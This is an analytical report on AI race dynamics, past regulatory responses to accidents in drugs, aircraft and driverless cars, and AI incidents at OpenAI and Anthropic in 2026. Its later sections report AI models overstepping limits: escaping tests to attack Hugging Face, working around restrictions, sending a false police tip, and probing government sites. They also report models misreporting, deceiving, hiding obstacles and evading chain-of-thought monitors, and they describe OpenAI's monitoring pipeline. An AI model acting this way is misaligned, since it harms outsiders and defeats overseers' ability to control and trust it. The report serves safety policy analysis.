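The figures from the earlier example show what this means. The loss *D* is 20, and the incident lowers the chance that the AI is safe from 90% to 64%. Suppose also that the prize is 5 and the cost of releasing is 2:

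| | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing first | +0.5 | −5.9 |
| Letting the rival release | −2 | −7.1 |

After the incident, a player expects to lose 5.9 by releasing, but it releases anyway because it expects to lose 7.1 if its rival releases first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players release at an expected loss the "suicide region". Before the incident, this region runs from a prize of 2.2, above which releasing first is better than following, to 4.4, above which releasing is worthwhile in its own right. After the incident, it runs from 3.1 to 14.2.

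Tan treats a warning shot as raising players' estimate of *D*, which cancels out and so has no effect on when they release. But an incident can also lower *π*, which doesn't cancel out. In the example, the lower *π* raises the prize needed to start a race from 2.2 to 3.1, so a race for a prize of 3 would stop. This effect is small compared with the rise in danger.

#### How a warning can speed up the race

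A warning shot can make things worse if each player believes it is more careful than its rival. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85% chance. Going first then lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, the reduction is worth 1. This "saviour premium" halves the prize needed to start a race, from 2.2 to 1.1. If a warning shot convinces the player that the loss would be 40, the premium doubles and the player will release its AI however small the prize is.

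The effect of a failure also depends on whose it was, and companies may slow down after their own failures but speed up after a rival's. If an accident at the rival lowered the player's confidence in the rival's AI from 85% to 80%, the effect would be the same as doubling the loss. If an accident at the player's own company lowered its confidence in its own AI to 85%, the premium would disappear, and the player would release only for a prize of about 2.4 or more.

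#### Changing the payoffs

Tan concludes that warning shots work only if they lead to new rules about who pays and who profits. A regulator could make a developer deposit money before a release, and keep the money if the developer went ahead without an independent safety certificate. Only the player that released would pay, so this cost wouldn't cancel out. For a player to make the choice that is best for both players together, the deposit would have to be twice the loss *D*, or 40 in the example. Nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still help, especially against disasters that people could survive.

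The players could also stop the race by sharing the prize. In the example, the loser would need a guaranteed third of it before the incident and 44% afterwards, because a more dangerous technology requires a more equal split.

### The assumption that waiting is useless

Tan's result depends on assuming that waiting does not lower the chance of catastrophe. If one player holds back, the other releases an equally dangerous AI. The model includes safety research that makes AI safer over time, but the players compare leading and following at the same moment, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of taking longer.

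Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect peace to continue, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of −7.1. With the other figures unchanged, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize reached 14.2, and that threshold would rise as war became more destructive.

AI companies are probably somewhere between these cases. Suppose a player thinks that if it waits, there is a probability *q* that its rival will release an equally dangerous AI, and that otherwise neither will release. After the incident, waiting is worth −7.1 × *q* and releasing is still worth −5.9, so the player releases only if *q* is above 83%. Before the incident, it would have released whatever the value of *q*. The warning can therefore lead a player to wait, but only if it sees a reasonable chance that its rival will wait too. If both companies take the same incident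 seriously, each has some reason to lower its estimate of *q*.

Tan accepts part of this. If the leader knew from reliable monitoring that a rival would be unable to release for a long time, it could stop worrying about being overtaken and weigh the risks normally. But near the end of the race, the player behind could also learn from monitoring that it was about to lose, and release in desperation.

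In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can pause and resume, the danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. When the leader pauses, safety research catches up and the risk falls for both firms, at least until the rival draws level. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms develop at full speed, and that safety research moves at 40% of that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then give up 6 percentage points of growth a year (60% of 10%), so two evenly matched firms do better by slowing down if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 6% a year. A warning shot that raised their estimate of that risk from 4% to 8% would make slowing down better for both, though each might still need to expect the other to slow down too.

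*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two states that can either race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Catastrophe harms both states here too, but a state that pauses makes its own development safe. The result depends on how bad the states think losing control would be, compared with the benefit of winning. They race if they aren't worried enough, and if they are extremely worried, both pause whatever the other does. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake.

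A warning shot could turn a race that two states can't escape into a situation where a joint pause would last if they trusted each other. Roussel and colleagues argue that worry about losing control is already rising. They cite an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and campaigns for a ban. The poll is good evidence of what the public wants, but in the model only the governments' own fear matters, and Trump was still dismissing the warnings as hoaxes in September 2026.

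## What accidents changed in drugs, aircraft and driverless cars

AI has had few serious accidents, so most evidence about how companies and governments respond to accidents comes from other industries. In drugs, aircraft and driverless cars, investigators have recorded in detail who knew about a danger, when they knew and what they did next.

### Drugs: two disasters and two stalled bills

In 1937, an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policed claims about ingredients, but according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, a new drug needed no formal government approval.

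That year, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors already used safely in tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". A few simple animal experiments would have shown that it was deadly.

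Reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October, and its laboratory identified the poison. The FDA then assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children, by The Scientist's count. At the same rate, the whole batch would have killed more than 4,000 people.

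The FDA could seize the drug only because of its name. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the agency could accuse Massengill of misbranding. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933, but the bill had stalled, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The new law required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

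Ballentine writes that Congress added the section on new drugs to the stalled bill to prevent another such tragedy. According to the FDA's own history, the public outcry also reshaped the bill's drug provisions as well as pushing it through. The stalled bill mattered because legislators could amend it quickly and had already settled most of their other disagreements about it.

Earlier deaths had not been enough to get the bill passed. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out at the time that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years. Perhaps the elixir had more effect because it killed over 100 people in two months and a laboratory could identify the poison. But those deaths also came when the bill was nearly ready.

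Thalidomide led to the next major change. A West German company began selling this sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. In the United States, a manufacturer applied to sell it in 1960, but the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug never went on general sale there.

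The 1938 law allowed Kelsey to refuse to approve thalidomide, but it also let the manufacturer hand out the drug for trials. The manufacturer gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors. At least 17 affected babies were born in the United States.

Congress again had a bill already under consideration. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about high drug prices, and his bill was in trouble when newspapers reported Kelsey's refusal in July 1962. Congress passed a revised version that October. The 1962 amendments ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA didn't object in time. They also required companies to get patients' consent for trials and to prove that their drugs worked.

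The final law left out Kefauver's main proposals on prices. Its requirement to prove that a drug works would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but its rules on approval and trials addressed real weaknesses. Thalidomide is the closest of these cases to a warning shot, because the United States tightened its law after a disaster that happened mostly in other countries.

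### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers had needed government approval for decades when Boeing developed the 737 MAX. Regulators approved it, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. It begins with competition from Airbus, which launched the A320neo in December 2010 with new engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing planned to respond with a new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its commercial division told employees he didn't expect to put new engines on the old 737. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August, Boeing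 had announced a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing wanted airlines to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and with the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it removed MCAS from the pilots' manual.

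The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The Columbian reported that Boeing's engineers did most of the work of showing that the MAX met safety rules, and did not reveal critical details to the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the arrangement did not ensure that the employees doing this work were independent enough. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

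#### The decision to keep flying

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to handle the problem, and Boeing began to redesign the software.

In December, the FAA estimated that if airlines kept flying the MAX without a software fix, it would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019.

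That decision looks less reckless when the estimate is scaled to the smaller fleet and the seven months until the fix. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. If about 350 aircraft flew for those seven months, they would add up to roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 2%.

But the calculation assumed that 99 pilots out of 100 would respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the chance would be nearly 20%. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes four seconds. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about this test.

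If an airliner flies about 3,000 hours a year, even the FAA's optimistic figure implies a crash every 29 million flight hours, more than 30 times the usual limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The FAA was therefore accepting a risk in an aircraft already in service that it would not knowingly have accepted in a new one.

#### The second crash

On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. Within two days, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and other countries had grounded the MAX. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the MAX the next day, after Boeing showed it that the two crashed flights had followed similar paths and that a part found in the wreckage was in a position that would have allowed MCAS to activate.

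AP (2023) reported that some FAA engineers wanted to ground the 737 Max soon after the second crash, but senior officials overruled them. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* quotes the watchdog's explanation that officials wanted more detailed data and that some early information suggested MCAS might not be the cause. Both accounts could be true. Other regulators grounded the aircraft because they couldn't be sure it was safe, but the FAA wanted evidence of a danger first.

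The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that investigators identified seven safety issues behind the crashes. The grounding lasted 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing put its costs at nearly $19 billion, more than twice what it had saved by not designing a new aircraft.

This time, Congress had no reform bill ready when the Lion Air plane crashed. Federal investigators had criticised the FAA's oversight after battery fires on Boeing's 787 in 2013, but a law passed weeks before the crash delegated more of the FAA's authority to manufacturers. Congress passed reforms in December 2020, after several investigations, including one by the Senate Commerce Committee. The reforms required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over the employees who do delegated work, but they didn't end delegation.

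The FAA has since acted faster. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight without killing anyone, and the agency grounded about 170 aircraft the next day.

### Driverless cars: Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the official investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and relied on a human operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

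A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. It rarely checked whether operators were paying attention. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

Arizona did not review companies' safety plans before testing, so Uber had little to withhold from state officials. Uber stopped all its tests on public roads the day after the Tempe collision, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When Uber resumed testing in December, it put two operators in each car and kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles an hour. Uber's improved software avoided the Tempe collision in a simulation.

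The rules changed much less than the company did. Sending the federal government a safety assessment was voluntary, and the NTSB recommended making it compulsory. It also recommended that Arizona approve safety plans before testing, but 20 months after the crash the state had no such process. In early 2026, the federal government still did not approve driverless systems before companies put them on the road, though since 2021 it has required them to report certain crashes.

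On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of an empty driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that when it met Cruise the next day, the company did not show it the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger and the missing information. Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars nationwide.

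Cruise later admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report about the crash. Federal and state penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

#### Did competitors slow down?

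After the Uber crash, Toyota and the chip company Nvidia briefly paused their own tests on public roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept testing and launched a paid service near Phoenix that December. It also kept operating after the Cruise crash, and California let it expand to Los Angeles in March 2024. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox had also begun carrying passengers.

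Driverless car operators tend to pause after a serious crash, but mainly when the car is their own. Stopping Waymo because of Cruise's mistake could have led to more injuries, if Waymo's safety figures are even roughly right. Waymo reports that its cars have had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. However, the company produced this comparison itself, and its cars still make mistakes. In December 2025, it recalled its software after several of them had passed stopped school buses.

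### Why some accidents changed the rules

| | Visible victims | Clear cause | Power to stop use | Rule ready to adopt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 105 deaths | Yes | Only because of the name | A stalled bill, without the key section | New law in eight months |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | About 10,000 babies, mostly abroad | Yes | Yes, before general sale | A bill mainly about prices | New law within a year |
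| 737 MAX, first crash | 189 deaths | Disputed | Yes | No | Advice to pilots |
| 737 MAX, second crash | 157 deaths | Yes, within days | Yes | No | Grounding in three days, new law in 21 months |
| Uber, 2018 | One death | Shared between the operator and Uber | Yes | A stalled bill with mixed effects | Changes at Uber |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | Yes, once officials had the full video | Yes | Existing permit rules | Permits suspended in three weeks |

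The two MAX crashes are the most useful comparison, because the aircraft, the regulator and its powers were the same. After the first, FAA officials focused on the pilots' mistakes and described the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". A second crash with the same pattern made that much harder to believe. In 2013, the FAA had grounded the 787 after two battery fires that caused no deaths, perhaps because no one could blame the pilots for them. This suggests that a clear cause can matter more than the number of deaths when a regulator decides whether to stop a product. But when the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, it was also under pressure from the many countries that had already done so.

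It seems to take more to pass a new law than to get a decision from a regulator. Both drug laws passed after many people had died or been injured, and in each case a bill was ready. Having a bill ready was not enough for driverless cars. When Uber's car killed the woman in Tempe, the House of Representatives had already passed a bill that would have made safety assessments compulsory. The bill would also have exempted many more driverless cars from existing safety standards and limited what states could require. The crash made some senators more wary of it, and it lapsed at the end of 2018.

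These cases suggest causes but can't prove them. They are famous partly because something changed afterwards, while accidents that changed nothing, like the dinitrophenol poisonings, are easier to forget. The cases also differ in many ways, including decade, industry and the politics of the time.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors could recover nearly all the elixir, and regulators could ground every MAX, but nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are public or stolen. A model withdrawn from sale could also still help its developer build the next one.

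The products in these cases also stayed the same long enough for investigators to learn from them. Every MAX had the same flaw, so one fix could cover the whole fleet. Uber could replay the Tempe collision with new software and see the car brake. Passing a repeated test is much weaker evidence that a retrained AI model has been fixed, and the next model may fail in a new way.

Refusing approval protected a country more from a dangerous drug or aircraft than it would from a dangerous AI model. Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies while Germans were taking it, and China grounded the MAX before the United States did. A country that refuses to approve an AI model may still suffer a cyberattack or a pandemic that someone abroad used the model to cause.

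Above all, each of these industries could survive its accidents and learn from them. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after two crashes, the second of which killed 157 people. If the worst AI accident could kill millions, a regulator that waited for a second accident to confirm the cause would risk far more deaths.

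## What the incidents of 2026 changed at OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI incidents of summer 2026 show how companies respond to a warning in which nobody died. In the months that followed, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed how they train, monitor and release models. Some of the changes paused training and others delayed a release. These are separate measures, since a company can stop training and still launch models it has already finished, or withhold a finished model while it trains the next one.

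### The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the models escaped from a closed test and reached the open internet. Without being told to, they then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, because it might have had material they needed to complete the test.

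The incident did little direct harm, as Amodei acknowledged, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind". The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks that summer, once breaking into Hugging Face.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed attacks that their models had carried out on their own initiative. ABC News points out that the companies had given these models internet access, deliberately or by mistake, so the models had not escaped containment. Better containment might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would do little to stop a model from misusing access it is supposed to have.

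Anthropic gave a fuller account on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The delay is more worrying than the tip, because Anthropic couldn't learn from the failure until it noticed it.

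### OpenAI's first pause

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again, with more limits, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

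The public learned of this pause on 18 August. ABC News reported that day that OpenAI "would pause" some training, but OpenAI's post describes the two-week pause in the past tense. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Many other jobs, including training and tests of its next model, Astra, also remained paused until they met new security requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

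#### The new monitoring

Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its frontier training runs. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes a system with several stages:

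1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful and more expensive automated investigators. They examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity.
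4. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the last rule, doubt is a reason to stop, so an engineer who gets a confusing alert can pause the model without first proving that it is dangerous.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds 20% to the computing power needed, so a company with a fixed amount could run only 83% (100/120) as much monitored work as before. If computing power were the only limit on that research, this would be like losing two months of every year, far longer than the pause. The real loss is probably smaller, because OpenAI can buy more computing power and doesn't monitor everything. Both the loss and the protection continue after the pause ends.

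### Astra's rating and release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, the model it was preparing to launch, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At the same time, it tightened security and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, although the attack on Hugging Face had not involved Astra.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra's release. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) noted that the release date had been unclear even before the announcement. Three days later, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually, so the open questions were when and with what safeguards.

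On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given to any model. A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

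Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Selected organisations got access first, paying customers were due to get it within days, and only a small group of trusted testers could use the model's most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI's framework allowed the release because the company judged Astra's safeguards good enough. Besides the jailbreak tests and the test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cited a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

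OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of its models. If Astra appears to be doing something unauthorised while using tools, the system can stop it. A ChatGPT user may then be asked to review the action, while a task running through another company's software ends. Inside OpenAI, a model of this kind now has to pass an alignment test before staff can start using it. The Hugging Face attack had shown that a check was needed at that stage.

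Because Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, OpenAI relied mainly on evidence that it was less inclined to misbehave.

### The second pause

Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI stopped training again. EconoTimes dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October and attributes it to the research model that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

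Early news reports suggested a different cause. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the decision to halt training came hours later. It also reported that Transluce, which evaluates AI models, had separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

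If EconoTimes has the dates right, the pause began five days before the Friday disclosure, so the disclosure can't have caused it. The research model is the better explanation. In both accounts, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

The September incident is the best evidence that the new monitoring works. OpenAI's monitors caught a model doing something it shouldn't, and the company stopped training before any comparable attack on an outsider. The incident is also evidence that the August repairs were incomplete. OpenAI had been adding network controls so that breaking one part of the research system would not be enough to reach the internet, but a month later a configuration mistake still gave a model some access.

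OpenAI kept releasing new products throughout the second pause. The change log for the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) records the addition of two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and of Dots, a set of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, on 29 September. None of these products required OpenAI to resume the training it had stopped, so customers would have had trouble noticing the pause.

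### The model OpenAI withheld and the one it released

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

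Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of whether the model stayed within the scope of its task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. These would be serious faults in any agent, and GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to need less supervision than earlier ones. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that observers had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

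The result also supports the argument that retraining a model may fix only the symptom. GPT-6 Astra had never attacked the surrounding security systems in the test based on Hugging Face, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. Within a month, the company had a successor that was worse at staying within its task. Whatever had made GPT-6 Astra better behaved did not fully carry over to the next model. (GPT-6.1 Astra could still have been better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, since Kanchwala compares it only with GPT-6 Astra.)

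OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

#### Was the released model safer?

The main findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the model that OpenAI withheld. The only way to compare GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 is therefore to see how each did against GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the card's findings:

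| Compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra (withheld) | GPT-6.2 Astra (released) |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within its task | Worse | Similar on most alignment tests, especially those of agents |
| Reporting honestly on its work | Worse | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |

The first row is encouraging because OpenAI seems to have fixed one fault, provided that the alignment tests for agents include the one that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on. The second row suggests that the other fault was not completely fixed. Suppose an agent can't open a spreadsheet and estimates the sales figures instead. If its report doesn't mention this, the customer may treat the guesses as real data. The GPT-6.2 card has a separate section on "blocker deception", which appears to cover this kind of behaviour.

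In other respects, GPT-6.2 Astra was more concerning than GPT-6 Astra. It showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted what it would refuse, which Mowshowitz says partly solved the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also found some misaligned behaviour.

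GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, which measures how much a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to the new models. The release may therefore have depended as much on these safeguards as on changes to the model itself.

Mowshowitz is not reassured by the similar alignment scores. He already thought GPT-6 Astra was "pretty misaligned", and he expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. He therefore takes a new model that only matches the old one's score as a sign that alignment is getting worse. OpenAI could reply that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Mowshowitz accepts that this is true for now.

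These comparisons leave OpenAI's standard unclear. If a new model had to be no worse than GPT-6 Astra in every respect, then GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard either. If the company allowed a small decline in one area, the public can't tell how small it had to be. If OpenAI had set a pass mark for each test before the results came in, and published it, the public could have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed.

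### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's August announcement by saying it didn't need a pause of its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. Claude had already sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police by then, although Anthropic probably hadn't noticed. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October make its August claim look overconfident.

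After finding those incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders if a model misbehaves during a test, but it makes the tests less realistic. A model that can reach only a copy of the internet might also detect more easily that it is being tested. The suspension doesn't cover ordinary internal use, where some of the unintended actions took place.

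On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced the next changes. Anthropic had moved staff to safety work, would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve other models, and would delay training its next model. Amodei presented these changes as first steps towards following the legislation he was proposing.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Some reports incorrectly described this delay as a pause in releases. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It planned to use the time to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment, and to wait longer if it was not satisfied with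 the progress by January.

Amodei said that no specific incident or concern was behind the six-week delay, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The incidents could still have influenced him more generally, since he had used the attack on Hugging Face in September to argue that the whole industry should slow down.

The 14-day wait addresses a danger that a release threshold does not cover. If Anthropic used a misaligned model to write training data or code for its successors, the misalignment could spread to them before anyone found it. The wait gives testers time to look for problems first, though the false tip to the police shows that some problems take longer than two weeks to find.

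The wait would slow Anthropic's research only a little if its new models were only slightly better than its old ones, because researchers could keep using the previous model. It would slow research more if each model greatly sped up work on the next. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every 90 days, researchers would spend 14 of those days, about 16% of the time, with the older one.

### How long the delays were

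| | What stopped | Type of delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training | 14 days |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training | At least 24 days, if the hold began with the two-week pause |
| OpenAI, 7 August–3 September | Launch of GPT-6 Astra | Release | Up to 27 days |
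| OpenAI, 20 September–1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | Training | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October–November | Launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled | Release | 17 to 47 days until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, November–January | Pretraining of its next model | Training | At least 42 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of a new model to improve others | Internal use | 14 days per model |

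The two release delays are the hardest to measure, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when it would have launched the models otherwise. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced it was slowing down, but the model might not have been ready to launch on 7 August anyway. The range for GPT-6.1 Astra covers every possible launch date in October and is based on the assumption that GPT-6.2 Astra did the job customers had expected of GPT-6.1 Astra.

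None of these delays is long by the standards of other industries. Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months after one of them killed a pedestrian, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. But those accidents killed people, while the worst of the AI incidents did little damage. Stopping some of its most important work for two weeks was a substantial response for a company that had lost no customers and injured nobody.

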